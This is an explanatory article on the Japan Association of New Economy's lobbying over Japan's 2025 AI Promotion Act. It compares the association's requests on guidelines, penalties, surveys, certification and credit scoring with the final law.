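# The Japan Association of New Economy on Japan's AI Promotion Act and binding AI rules

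## The association and Japan's debate over an AI law up to December 2024

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE; in Japanese, Shin Keizai Renmei) is a business lobby of mostly internet and technology companies, led by Hiroshi Mikitani, the founder and chairman of the e-commerce group Rakuten. JANE petitions the Japanese government on digital policy, and since early 2024 it has filed opinions on how the state should govern artificial intelligence. In that time Japan moved from guidelines alone to a statute, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025. Business groups had to decide which AI rules should bind companies by law and which should remain advice.

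### Who belongs to JANE

The association began in February 2010 as the Japan e-Business Association, according to JANE's press page, and took its present name in June 2012, when it widened its aims beyond e-commerce. Between those dates, Mikitani left Keidanren, the federation that has represented big Japanese business since 1946. In Rakuten Today's *Questioning the status quo* (2016), Mikitani dated his departure to 2011 and repeated a description of JANE and Keidanren as "180 degrees apart". By this account, JANE owed nothing to conventional industries and vested interests, and worked for open markets through regulatory reform.

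That account comes from one side, but the two memberships do differ. Keidanren had 1,580 member companies in April 2026, along with 103 national industry associations and regional bodies for all 47 prefectures. It describes its work as building consensus across the business community. JANE is about a third of that size, with 553 members on 1 January 2025 and 533 at the end of September, according to JANE (2025). Company founders make up more than half of its roughly 50 board members and executives.

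The member list in JANE's (2025) January brochure includes Rakuten, the advertising and games company CyberAgent, the online marketplace Mercari, the accounting-software firms freee and Money Forward, and the AI developers Preferred Networks and PKSHA Technology. The Japanese arms of Microsoft, Salesforce and Tencent are also members. Because the list also includes a brewer, a life insurer and several builders, "new economy" describes the association's leadership better than its whole membership.

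JANE's basic principle is "Give more authority to private sector". Its tenth-anniversary programme calls for a common-law approach that avoids "pre-emptive regulations", and for a review of whether Japan still needs each of its sector-specific business laws. It also asks for new statutes: a basic act on immigration, an act to promote blockchain businesses, and rules to stop app-store operators from impeding competition and to regulate their fees. JANE therefore came to the AI debate wary of laws that restrict a business in advance, but willing to seek legislation that opens a market or restrains a dominant firm.

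### Hard law and soft law

Hard law means binding rules set by a statute, or by officials under a statute, whether or not there is a penalty for breaking them. One example is Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which already applies to AI. In June 2023 the commission that enforces the Act warned companies and public bodies to comply with it when they use generative AI services. Soft law means guidelines, codes and principles that the state issues or endorses but that create no legal duty, such as the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024.

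Both examples appear in the Cabinet Office's *中間とりまとめ（案）*, the draft interim report on AI legislation that two government panels approved in December 2024. The panels also set out the advantages and drawbacks of each kind of rule. Penalties let a public authority compel obedience, but they can hold back the field they cover, and legislators need time to define their scope clearly enough. Guidelines can follow the technology quickly and do less harm to innovation, but they may leave the state dependent on companies' goodwill. The panels also noted a middle course, a statute that names companies' duties without regulating the companies further, which still exerts some discipline on both foreign and Japanese firms.

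### From guidelines towards a statute

The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) describes Japan's AI policy as an agile "soft-law approach". JANE's members heard a challenge to that approach at a study session on 24 February 2023. In a talk on AI regulation abroad, *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe (2023) argued that bills in the European Union, the United States and Canada were converging, and asked whether Japan would join them or go its own way. Sanbe was giving his own view, and JANE only hosted the talk.

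The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had set up an AI project team the month before, under the lawmaker Masaaki Taira. According to the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the team's first white paper, in April 2023, discussed legal regulation and the need for a new strategy and a central body to run AI policy.

In February 2024 members of the team went much further. They published a private proposal for a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI", which the law firm behind Atsumi & Sakai's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) summarised. The bill covered only developers of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) above a certain scale, and left out small models and startups. It gave those developers seven duties:

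- to run safety tests, inside and outside the company, in high-risk areas;
- to share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- to invest in security for unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- to have third parties detect and report vulnerabilities;
- to notify users of the use of generative AI;
- to disclose what their systems can and cannot do;
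- to promote research on social risks.

Developers would report regularly to the state, and a breach of the reporting duty or of an order could bring fines or criminal penalties. The state would set developers' obligations, and the private sector, including business associations, would work out how to meet them. This arrangement, which Atsumi & Sakai call co-regulation, would have let bodies like JANE help write the standards. JANE's log of its AI work in 2024 lists two written opinions, one on copyright and one on the business guidelines, and two seminars with officials, but has no entry for the bill.

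In April, the LDP's own *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) took a milder line, proposing to ensure safety through "soft law and minimum necessary hard law", with voluntary action as the base. In May, a Cabinet Office team issued a paper on how to think about AI rules. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) treats the February proposal and the May paper as strong signs that Japan was heading for broader regulation, since both recommended new rules for large foundation models. The April wording fits that reading less well, and the February bill was the work of individual members.

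Meanwhile, the communications and industry ministries released a draft of the AI Guidelines for Business in January 2024 and published the first version in April. The guidelines are voluntary and cover businesses of any size that develop, provide or use AI. Their ten headings include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability.

### JANE's opinion on the draft guidelines

JANE filed its comments on the draft guidelines on 19 February 2024 under Mikitani's name. They were addressed to the communications ministry and titled *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対する意見書* (2024). JANE declined to give a final verdict on the draft. It asked the ministries to consider whether the text promoted the use of AI or obstructed industry and regulated too much. JANE thought nobody could settle that without knowing what would happen on legislation and certification and how the ministries would apply the guidelines.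 It said the detailed points that followed came from member companies.

One of them concerned the line between soft and hard law. The guidelines were in principle non-binding, yet some passages covered things that existing statutes already required. JANE asked the ministries to specify which passages were examples that companies could choose whether to follow, and which affected the reading of a statute or described something companies had to do. It was objecting to the unclear drafting and did not challenge the underlying legal duties. The distinction matters in practice because a company that cannot tell which passages are binding will probably treat them all as binding.

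JANE's more specific complaint about burden concerned the passages on keeping development verifiable, documenting it, and explaining to others how a developer had followed the common principles. All of these would generate records, which might slow a startup with few staff in building and releasing its products. The draft also asked companies to tell stakeholders how they had collected and labelled data, how they had trained and evaluated a model, and which underlying model they used. JANE replied that such information was often the core of a service's value. The draft allowed for trade secrets, but JANE thought a company could hardly judge from it how much disclosure the ministries expected. The association proposed different levels of self-regulation, depending on the type of model, how far the company took part in building it, and how much the product could affect a person's life or property.

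Some of JANE's requests reflected its members' business interests. The draft told companies to consider involving humans so that AI would not make unfair decisions on its own. JANE replied that advertisers commonly used AI to sort audiences into segments without human involvement, and that this was not necessarily unfair. It wanted the text to call for human judgment only where fairness was in doubt.

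Elsewhere, JANE asked for additions to the guidelines. It suggested including an example of good disclosure to show developers how to state whether they train on user input. It also asked for advice to business users on keeping confidential material out of AI systems, numerical indicators on privacy and security, and a clearer definition of the "advanced AI systems" to which extra principles applied. To give companies a reason to comply, it wanted the ministries to spell out the benefits of following the guidelines and consider a certification scheme that would let companies advertise their compliance.

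### The AI Policy Study Group

In July 2024 the government created the AI Policy Study Group under its AI Strategy Council and asked it to consider, among other things, whether Japan needed an AI law. At the group's first meeting in August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave it four principles: to balance innovation against risk, to keep rules flexible, to align them with other countries' rules, and to ensure that the government bought and used AI properly.

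The Cabinet Office's roster for the group, *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿*, lists 14 members, including the chair, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo. An executive of the electronics company NEC represented Keidanren. The vice-chair of the Software Association of Japan and officers of a deep-learning industry association and a consumer advisers' association were also members, but JANE had no seat.

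The group also did not hear JANE as a witness. It took evidence from 15 companies, experts and public bodies over three sessions in August and September, and JANE is not in the list annexed to the Cabinet Office draft. Two JANE members testified on their own behalf and disagreed about whether new law was needed. According to the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of 10 September, Preferred Networks considered soft law and existing statutes sufficient. Its representative saw no social problem that existing law could not address, favoured legislation only where market pressure did not work, and opposed rules based on a model's size. The Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records that two days later Microsoft's Japanese arm proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government. It also proposed a threshold based on computing power and a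 licence system for computing infrastructure to support the notification duty. A single JANE position on frontier models would have had to reconcile these views.

Most of the other companies leaned towards soft law. The telecoms group NTT wanted guidelines first, then binding rules based on documented cases of harm. Members of the study group drew different lessons from the hearings. One said that soft law alone lacked force, and another that regulation could protect companies as well as constrain them.

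### The draft interim report

The council and the study group approved the draft together on 26 December 2024. The panels were worried about public distrust of AI and about its slow adoption in Japan. Heavier rules might reassure the public but also deter companies. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of the 17 countries surveyed, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. In Japan, 9.1% of individuals used generative AI, against 46.3% in the United States.

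In the Cabinet Office draft, the panels recommended that the state respect companies' own initiative and regulate by law only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to deal with a risk. Where a law already covered a field, officials should use it first. Ministries would continue to regulate medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services under the laws for those sectors, and would consider new rules if a risk emerged that those laws could not address. Any new regulation should protect only interests that truly need it, make clear what companies may do, and be manageable for startups.

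Even so, the panels wanted a statute soon, mostly to give the government itself tasks and powers. The statute should establish a central body for AI policy, with authority to seek cooperation from other ministries, and require a national strategy. The government should issue guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, the principles the G7 countries agreed in 2023, and encourage companies to follow them. It should also be able to ask companies for information, investigate serious incidents, advise those responsible and inform the public. The panels wanted a legal basis for these requests because investigations would fail without companies' cooperation, but they proposed no penalty for refusing. The same rules would apply to foreign companies, since they supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

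In February, JANE had argued that developers and providers should disclose only what is truly necessary, because wider demands would burden them and expose trade secrets. The panels' position on disclosure was close to this. Preferred Networks and the AI company ABEJA had raised similar concerns at the hearings, so the overlap is weak evidence of JANE's influence.

The preference for voluntary effort rested partly on a belief that Japanese companies are unusually careful to obey rules, and that a new regulation might therefore make them hold back more than it required. At the December meeting, one panel member offered contrary evidence, complaining that few Japanese companies knew the OECD's AI principles and that some did not appear to follow them. The remark is recorded in the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), which do not attribute members' remarks.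 The member gave the example of recruitment, where the principles call for people to be able to challenge a decision that AI has made against them. Another member asked for strict legislation against AI-enabled consumer fraud.

Neither opposed the draft. Matsuo told the meeting that the draft went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida that autumn, instructed ministers to bring a bill to parliament early. The government put the draft out for public comment, and JANE replied in January 2025.

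## What the association told the government in January 2025

JANE's *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2024) is dated 23 January of Reiwa 6 (2024), but the year should be 2025. The date given is eleven months before the panels approved the draft that the letter discusses. The Cabinet Office held the consultation from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, so JANE filed on the last day.

The reply form asked for a page and line number with each comment and a label of "agree" or "oppose". JANE made 19 entries and marked 17 of them "agree", but the labels are a poor guide to how satisfied it was. In one "agree" entry, JANE asked the government to leave a whole use of AI out of the bill. One of the two "oppose" entries concerned certification. In the other, on professional licensing laws, JANE noted that it agreed in general but had concerns about particulars.

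### Soft law first, more law if needed

JANE supported the panels' preference for voluntary effort. It said policy should be based on soft law, with only the minimum necessary hard law, and should adapt quickly as the technology changes. The ruling LDP had already taken this position, in almost the same terms, in its April 2024 white paper.

JANE attached the formula to the draft's passage on a national strategy. From that passage and the draft's conclusion it drew an order in which the government should act:

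1. adopt a basic plan that aims both to promote innovation and to deal with risk;
2. issue guidelines;
3. survey companies to learn what they are doing;
4. develop the system further where necessary.

JANE argued that this process could make AI safer without excessive regulation or penalties and would also help attract foreign investment, though it gave no evidence for the claim about investment. In the fourth step, JANE conceded that more rules might follow, but it set no test for when they would become necessary. The panels had set no test either. In the Cabinet Office draft, they recommended only that the government keep studying the legal framework after taking the first measures. Without a test, a company that disliked a proposed rule could always reply that the surveys had not yet proved the need for it.

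JANE also wanted the statute's basic principles to commit the state to encouraging private innovation while dealing with risk. It argued for safety largely on commercial grounds. Many Japanese companies were uneasy about AI's unstable quality, and JANE thought the technology would not spread until that unease went away. In four entries it asked officials to listen to business on the bill, the new central body's work, surveys, and the guidelines and their later revisions. JANE had not sat on the study group, and regular consultation would have given it more say.

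JANE recognized that soft law can be hard on smaller companies, because each company decides for itself how to respond to a guideline and a startup with few staff may struggle to work out how much is enough. It asked the panels to promise more worked examples for companies of different sizes. It also wanted the government to organize its overlapping documents on one website, with a contact point for questions. Those documents included the AI Guidelines for Business, the Hiroshima AI Process texts and the Agency for Cultural Affairs' paper on AI and copyright.

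### Duties without penalties

JANE favored the middle option the panels had noted, a statute that names companies' duties but sets no penalties. It said that responding to risk was indispensable but that promoting innovation was the most urgent task, and warned that penalties could discourage research and development. It said the state should instead make the rules effective through "certain obligations and responsibilities".

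JANE thereby accepted some hard law, but how much is unclear. It named no specific obligation, and its phrase combines *gimu*, a legal obligation, with the weaker *sekimu*, a responsibility, which Japanese legislators often use for general duties that no authority enforces. The wording could fit either a strict duty to report incidents or a broad appeal to cooperate.

JANE's comment supported a decision that officials had already reached. On 20 January, three days before JANE filed it, Jiji Press (2025) reported that the bill would contain neither penalties nor improvement orders. Officials would be able to investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not handle, advise the companies involved and publish their names. They were also considering a *sekimu* for AI companies to cooperate, for example by providing information.

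Such duties will probably work best on companies with a reputation to protect in Japan. One member of the public told the consultation that even a voluntary request from the government can amount to compulsion in practice. If the panels were right about how carefully Japanese companies obey rules, a penalty would do little to improve these companies' compliance, and it might well lead a cautious legal department to stop a project whose legal position was unclear. JANE gave no example of a company dropping a project for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

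Multinationals with staff and customers in Japan have similar reasons to cooperate. Salesforce's Japanese arm, a JANE member, promised in the Cabinet Office consultation to respond in good faith when the government needed information about emerging risks. The panels suggested contacting foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives. A company that has no branch or representative in Japan, and serves Japanese users only over the internet, risks much less by ignoring a request.

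Fraudsters risk even less, since publishing a name does little to someone who trades under a false one. Fraud would still be a crime under criminal law without penalties in the AI law, but officials could not use the AI law alone to force fraudsters to answer questions. In March, The Japan News' editorial *AI Bill* (2025) urged the government and the parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective.

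### Foreign rivals

JANE's comment on foreign companies exposes a weakness in its case against penalties. The panels wanted the law to cover foreign companies because exempting them would put domestic ones at a disadvantage. JANE worried that even if the law covered them, Japanese companies would obey it while foreign rivals might not, leaving those that obeyed at a disadvantage. It asked the government to design the law to account for this possibility.

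But if foreign rivals do ignore the rules, duties without penalties will mainly constrain the companies that would have complied anyway. JANE could reply that light duties are easy to obey, so a law-abiding company would not fall far behind. That would limit the harm to domestic companies, but foreign ones would still have no new reason to comply.

In the same consultation, SoftBank described a harder case, in which foreign companies weigh the risk of penalties against the profit and move into legal grey areas. Even a fine would not deter these companies unless it exceeded their gain. In June 2026, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council called for stronger enforcement to secure fair conditions of competition in the age of AI. Stronger enforcement follows more directly from JANE's premise than duties without penalties do.

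The premise is open to doubt. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected to the draft's emphasis on Japanese companies' respect for the law, saying that many foreign companies have higher ethical standards than domestic ones. JANE did not identify a foreign company that had broken a rule its Japanese rivals kept. Its closest example, in its entry on licensing laws, was a complaint that general chatbots such as Google's Gemini recommend insurance products while companies launching a dedicated advice service must proceed cautiously.

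JANE was more willing to see the state restrain powerful foreign companies through competition policy. In February 2025, JANE told the British competition authority in its *Response to Invitation to comment on Strategic Market Status Investigations* (2025) that it was critically important to address the dominance of Apple and Google in mobile software. Two weeks later, in policy requests to the Japanese government, JANE warned that Japan could become a "colony" of hyperscalers, the companies with the largest server resources. JANE had expressed a milder version of this concern in its January submission, where it asked the government to discuss leaks of technology, infringement of intellectual property and manipulation of market competition once the central body for AI policy existed.

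### Investigations and surveys

JANE accepted state investigations. In its entry on foreign companies, it wrote that the government should avoid laws that inhibit innovation, but that to deal with malicious operators the government needed to investigate and gather information from industry, and needed the legal means to do so. JANE did not say whether companies should have to answer.

JANE was more guarded about routine surveys. The panels wanted the government to find out how companies were ensuring transparency and proper conduct, and then to provide support or act under existing laws. To spare well-run companies an unnecessary burden, JANE asked for a clear policy against excessive inquiries and a threshold for which companies would be surveyed, set at a level the public and business could accept.

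JANE did not propose a figure for the threshold or say whether it should be based on users, revenue, computing power or some other measure. A threshold based on company size would protect startups, but it would also let small malicious operators escape notice. One based on model size could miss some highly capable models, since the panels observed that some of these no longer depend on scale. The two comments fit together best if the threshold applies only to routine surveys and officials can investigate suspected abusers of any size, though JANE did not say this explicitly.

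The panels wanted officials to investigate serious incidents. JANE answered that existing law should already cover most grave violations of people's rights, and asked the government to keep any new procedure consistent with it. The draft largely supports JANE's view, since the panels listed 14 kinds of AI risk and matched 12 of them with existing statutes. They found no law for the loss of control over artificial general intelligence, or for the harm a person may suffer from becoming absorbed in conversations with an AI, such as suicide. A law can also prohibit a harm without requiring anyone to find out how an AI system caused it, and the panels wanted to fill that gap.

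### Telling users, and protecting their data

On one point, JANE asked for more than the panels had proposed. The draft recommended technical measures, such as digital watermarks and records of where content came from, to help people recognise AI-generated content. JANE noted that the Hiroshima AI Process also recommended watermarks, and that EU law required companies to tell consumers when a service used AI. It asked the government to consider a similar duty for Japanese AI service providers when preparing the new guidelines.

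The Cabinet Office filed this comment under a heading that called for compulsory labelling of generative AI, alongside demands from the Recording Industry Association of Japan and others. JANE had asked only that the government consider such a duty while writing non-binding guidelines. The request shows that JANE did not object to every rule of European origin. A notice to users is cheap to provide, and JANE thought the transparency would encourage people to use AI.

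JANE based its first request about a named security technology, confidential computing, on the same passage. Companies commonly encrypt data when they store or send it, but a computer usually has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing also keeps the data hidden during processing, usually inside a protected area of the hardware. For instance, a hospital could run patient records through an AI model on a rented server with less risk that the server's operator would see them.

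JANE pointed out that Japan's Digital Agency already required confidential computing for the Government Cloud, which public bodies share, and that adoption was growing abroad. It asked the government to publish information on this and other practical ways of improving safety, but not to require companies to use them. Such a requirement would have been hard to reconcile with the panels' principle that regulation should not force or favour a particular technology. JANE (2025) repeated the request late in the year in nearly the same words, adding that organisations abroad were adopting the technology for generative AI.

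### Certification

The panels expected that if the state gave companies an incentive to get certified, more would do so, the public would feel safer using AI, and demand would grow. JANE marked this passage "oppose". It wrote that many certification schemes the government had created for Japan alone had raised costs and kept startups out, without helping innovation. It also doubted that any body could assess such advanced technology competently and neutrally. JANE warned that rule-making itself might become like the Galápagos, a common Japanese image for products that evolve in isolation from world markets.

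JANE named none of the failed schemes. The panels had written that domestic arrangements should follow international norms, and had noted the work under way at the international standards body ISO. They had not proposed a scheme for Japan alone, so JANE was objecting to one that officials might later create. Amazon and Hitachi, which had experience in the field, made comments that supported JANE's doubt about assessors. Amazon told the consultation that AI still lacked a robust system of independent audit, and Hitachi considered third-party technical certification extremely difficult.

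JANE did not oppose certification as such, and had suggested a scheme itself in February 2024. In January 2025, in an entry marked "agree", it urged the government to decide quickly what kind of scheme Japan should have, because international discussions might move faster than expected. It wanted a scheme that did not overburden companies and gave them a certificate with commercial value. The Cabinet Office therefore listed JANE both among those urging caution and among those who considered third-party certification important.

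ISO had already published an international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Certification against it covers how an organisation manages AI, which avoids some of the difficulty of testing a product but gives customers less information about whether a particular product is safe. JANE did not say which kind of assurance it wanted, although it asked the government to explain its thinking on the quality of AI services.

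### Credit scoring and unintended liability

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and places extra duties on the companies behind them. JANE asked the Japanese government to exclude this use from its bill because the Instalment Sales Act and the Money Lending Business Act already regulated the field. The association had an obvious commercial interest in the request, since it was led by the chairman of Rakuten, whose group includes a credit-card company.

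JANE marked the entry "agree" but went further than the passage it cited. The panels preferred to use existing laws first, which would still allow a new rule if those laws proved inadequate. But excluding credit scoring from the bill would keep it out of the new framework from the start.

JANE did not explain how the two lending laws would deal with risks particular to AI, such as a biased score that shuts a person out of credit for reasons neither the applicant nor the lender can see. In the Cabinet Office draft, the panels' list of laws relevant to biased AI includes statutes on employment, privacy and discrimination, but neither of the lending laws. The list covers only the main laws and uses hiring as its example, so the omission does not prove that the lending laws are inadequate. However, JANE could not rely on the draft to show that they were sufficient.

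JANE wrote that companies wanted to avoid improper uses of AI, such as discriminatory ones, but found it hard to tell which uses were improper, and that this uncertainty could deter them. It wanted the government to lead efforts to build a social consensus on proper use. It also asked the government to protect companies that were boldly promoting AI from unintentionally incurring legal liability until that consensus was reached.

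Clearer rules would help both companies and the people affected by their systems, but protecting companies from liability in the meantime would shift losses to the people they injure. Japanese tort law generally requires intent or negligence, so a company that takes reasonable care already has a defence in most cases. Further protection would matter most to companies that had been careless without meaning harm. JANE set no condition for the protection, such as compliance with the AI Guidelines for Business, and did not suggest who should compensate the victims.

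## The 2025 Act compared with what the association had asked for

JANE was one of 38 organisations that answered the consultation, alongside 1,868 individuals. The Cabinet Office counted 340 comments from the organisations and 4,217 from the individuals. The individuals mainly complained that existing laws and guidelines were not enough. They asked for regulation with penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data, and measures such as watermarks against deepfakes. The organisations wrote mostly about surveys and certification, which they did not want to become excessive, so JANE's worries about both were common among them. The totals do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and could file several comments each.

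### From the draft to the final interim report

The panels approved the final interim report on 4 February 2025, twelve days after the consultation closed. According to the minutes of their joint meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), officials told members that the revisions did not change the substance, and nobody objected to the text.

The panels' draft used the phrase a law "without regulation" for a statute that only names companies' duties. The AI Governance Association found this unclear and suggested that the panels meant a law without sanctions. The Cabinet Office's final text clarified this by changing the phrase to a law "without penalties", which was also what JANE had supported.

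The panels also revised their list of AI risks and the statutes that apply to them. At an individual's suggestion, they added the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures as a law relevant to people who become absorbed in conversations with an AI. That left loss of control over artificial general intelligence as the only listed risk with no corresponding law. But the suicide act mainly concerns public prevention policy, so listing it gave chatbot companies no specific new duty.

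Other additions were more demanding. The panels wrote that the government should consider having its future guideline cover efforts to reduce improper outputs, disclosure of a system's risks, and suitable transparency about training data. They also added fundamental rights, especially privacy, to the principles that officials must respect when they ask companies for information.

Most of JANE's comments received a standard reply that they would serve as reference for future policy. The Cabinet Office promised revisions in response to two groups of comments that included JANE's. One group was about combining soft law with the minimum necessary hard law, but the draft's key sentence on that combination appeared unchanged in the final report.

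The other group included JANE's request that the government consider making AI providers tell users when a service uses AI. On this point, the panels added that some countries required such notices, or labels on AI-generated content, and that Japan needed to watch these examples. The addition cannot be credited to JANE alone, because the recording industry and an animation association had made stronger demands under the same heading. Even so, this passage about a possible new duty on companies is the clearest sign of JANE's submission in the final report.

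### What the Act contains

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Act took effect on 4 June, except for the provisions on the basic plan and the headquarters, which took effect on 1 September, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026) by the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) has only 28 articles. The last ten deal with the AI Strategic Headquarters, the central body the panels had wanted. The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member. It can ask other public bodies to cooperate. Article 18 covers the AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's policy for promoting AI research and use.

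Article 13 provides for a government guideline in line with international norms. The AI Strategy Council's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that Prime Minister Ishiba asked officials on 2 June to prepare it by winter. He called it a guideline that those who develop and use AI "should comply with", although it is not legally binding.

Under Article 16, the government will collect information and investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025). Officials can then give companies guidance and advice, and inform the public.

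The Act also sets out responsibilities for the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and citizens. Businesses must cooperate with public bodies' measures, but the Act contains no penalties. One Asia Lawyers considers Article 7 the only article that addresses companies in practice.

JANE had asked for "certain obligations and responsibilities", and the duty to cooperate has features of both. The Japanese text of Japanese Law Translation's bilingual *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) puts the duty under the heading *sekimu*, the weaker of JANE's two terms. But the verb means "must cooperate", which is stronger than "should try to cooperate". A company that refuses therefore fails in a legal duty, though officials cannot fine it under the Act.

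Finally, a supplementary provision commits the government to reviewing the Act and taking further measures if they prove necessary.

### JANE's requests and the outcome

The table compares JANE's main requests of January 2025 with the Act.

| JANE's request | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic principles that commit the state to encouraging private innovation while dealing with risk | Principles on competitiveness and transparency, but none on private initiative | Partly met |
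| Duties without penalties | A duty to cooperate, with no penalty | Met |
| Legal means to investigate malicious operators | Investigations, guidance and advice under Article 16 | Met |
| A threshold for surveys and a policy against excessive inquiries | No limit in the Act, but a parliamentary resolution against excessive burdens | Partly met |
| An early decision on certification, without a burdensome scheme peculiar to Japan | No certification scheme | Not addressed |
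| Exclusion of credit scoring, which lending laws already regulate | No exclusion, but no extra duties either | Partly met |
| A review of how professional licensing laws apply to AI | No provision | Not addressed |

The Cabinet Office presents the Act as a way to promote innovation while mitigating risks, which is the balance JANE wanted. JANE had also wanted the text to name the private sector as the source of innovation, but the Act's four principles instead cover research capability and competitiveness, coordinated promotion from basic research to use, transparency, and leadership in international cooperation.

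JANE had not asked for officials to have the power to compel answers in investigations, and the Act does not give them that power, so they may still learn nothing from an operator who ignores them.

The limit on surveys came from a supplementary resolution that the upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted on 27 May, the day before the Act passed. Such resolutions tell the government how legislators expect it to apply a law, but are not legally binding. The committee asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure when they survey, guide or advise companies. It also asked them to reduce duplicate reporting by companies that already report under the Hiroshima AI Process. This is close to the policy JANE had requested, but without the threshold.

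The Act has no provisions on certification. Companies therefore avoid a costly Japanese scheme for now, but they also lack the commercially useful certificate that JANE had wanted the government to plan quickly.

The Act does not include the exemption for credit scoring that JANE requested, and a lender that uses AI has the same duty to cooperate as any other business. But the Act also has no high-risk category like the EU's, so JANE's members avoided the additional duties that had prompted the request.

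### Why a match does not prove influence

JANE wanted the government to start with a plan, followed by guidelines, surveys, and then further rules if necessary. The Act broadly matches this order, but much of what JANE endorsed was already in the draft, and JANE's submission attributed the main steps to it.

Officials had also started writing the bill. The Cabinet Office's December 2024 outline already included the headquarters, the basic plan, responsibilities for businesses and four principles similar to those in the Act. By 20 January, before JANE filed its comments, the Cabinet Office was revising the wording of individual articles. One question was whether the articles on public "understanding and interest" should refer to AI itself or to the promotion of its research and development.

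At the panels' February meeting, Masaaki Taira, then digital minister and formerly the leader of the LDP's AI project team, said the government would not waver from its basic stance of minimising AI's risks and maximising its benefits.

Even the resolution on survey burdens is weak evidence of JANE's influence. Hitachi had also asked for limits on surveys, and both Hitachi and JEITA had asked the government to protect trade secrets. JANE may have persuaded officials earlier or in private, but the public record doesn't establish whether it did.

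No statement by JANE or Mikitani on the bill or its passage has been found, which does not show whether JANE welcomed the Act or was disappointed by it. In its policy requests of 25 February 2025, three weeks after the panels finished their report, JANE proposed five main reforms, covering tax, immigration, working practices, local government finance and regulation.

### The case for stronger rules

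Supporters of binding rules can cite the government's own evidence. In the KPMG survey, 77% of Japanese respondents wanted AI regulated, but this put Japan only near the middle of the countries surveyed, and those respondents did not necessarily want penalties or a single AI statute. Only 13% thought current rules made AI safe to use. That figure is harder to dismiss, because the government was relying heavily on current rules.

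The final interim report also includes a Japanese survey of 4,000 people. When asked what they wanted from the government, 66% chose stronger legal measures against AI misuse and AI-related crime, the most common answer. The Act has no penalties, so it does little to meet that demand directly.

Rights holders wanted binding rules that would let them find out how developers had used their work. In the consultation, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association asked for compulsory disclosure of training data. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted developers to keep records of the works they used and release the information through a set procedure. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute, because a musician who cannot find out whether a developer used a recording has little chance of enforcing any rights in it. The animation association NAFCA complained that Japan was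 sacrificing its own people's rights while other countries tightened their rules.

The National Association of Consumer Affairs Advisers wanted the same rules for domestic and foreign companies, so that consumers could use AI services with confidence. It also wanted the government to consider rules for AI that could seriously affect life, health or property, according to the severity of the risk. At the February meeting, one panel member argued that innovation and regulation did not necessarily conflict, but that where they did, the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation.

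The upper house committee's resolution left room for tougher measures. It called on the government to study effective ways of dealing with foreign companies, and with any company that does not follow official guidance, and to act on the results. It said the government should consider regulation graded by risk if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not easily handle. The panels had proposed a similar test, but only for AI that could endanger life and physical safety or cause systemic failures, as in medical devices and self-driving cars. The committee applied the test to AI in general, although officials would still have to decide when existing law had failed. The committee also asked the government to consider legislation on intellectual property and publicity rights where necessary.

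In a November 2025 conference paper, *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*, Keita Nakayama of Waseda University used the Act as a case study of what the title calls the "essential problems" of Japan's science and technology law and policy.

### The reply: existing law and social pressure

The main answer to these demands is that companies in Japan already face binding law. To support this, the panels added three recent criminal cases to the final interim report. In one, somebody put celebrities' faces on performers in sexual videos, which involved defamation and copyright law. In another, somebody used generative AI to write a computer virus. The third was a fraud based on a female character created with AI.

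These cases are good evidence that existing law can be applied to people who misuse AI. They are weaker evidence about the companies that build it, because the panels cited offences by users. A developer can comply with criminal law while doing little to test a model or explain its risks.

Social pressure may fill some of that gap. One Asia Lawyers warns businesses not to assume that they need do nothing because there are no binding rules, since the Article 13 guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business shape what companies do in practice. Companies may also worry about how ignoring official guidance would affect their customers and reputation.

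A member of the AI Strategy Council went further at the June meeting and argued that the lack of penalties could be an advantage. The member acknowledged differing views on the Act's weak enforcement, but said that even when a law carries penalties, officials sometimes hesitate to use strong powers in unclear cases. Without penalties, the member argued, officials and companies might both be more willing to raise problems early. According to the council's minutes, the member hoped the headquarters would use this freedom to address problems that involve several laws, or that people had so far mostly settled through private claims. The member also said that amending a law can take years, by which time the technology may have changed.

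This argument is plausible for companies that want a good relationship with the government, but it depends on officials actively using their powers. It leaves open how they would deal with a foreign company that has little at stake in Japan, or with one that refuses to cooperate. The upper house committee had asked the government to find effective measures for such companies.

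## The association's demands since the Act, June 2025 to December 2026

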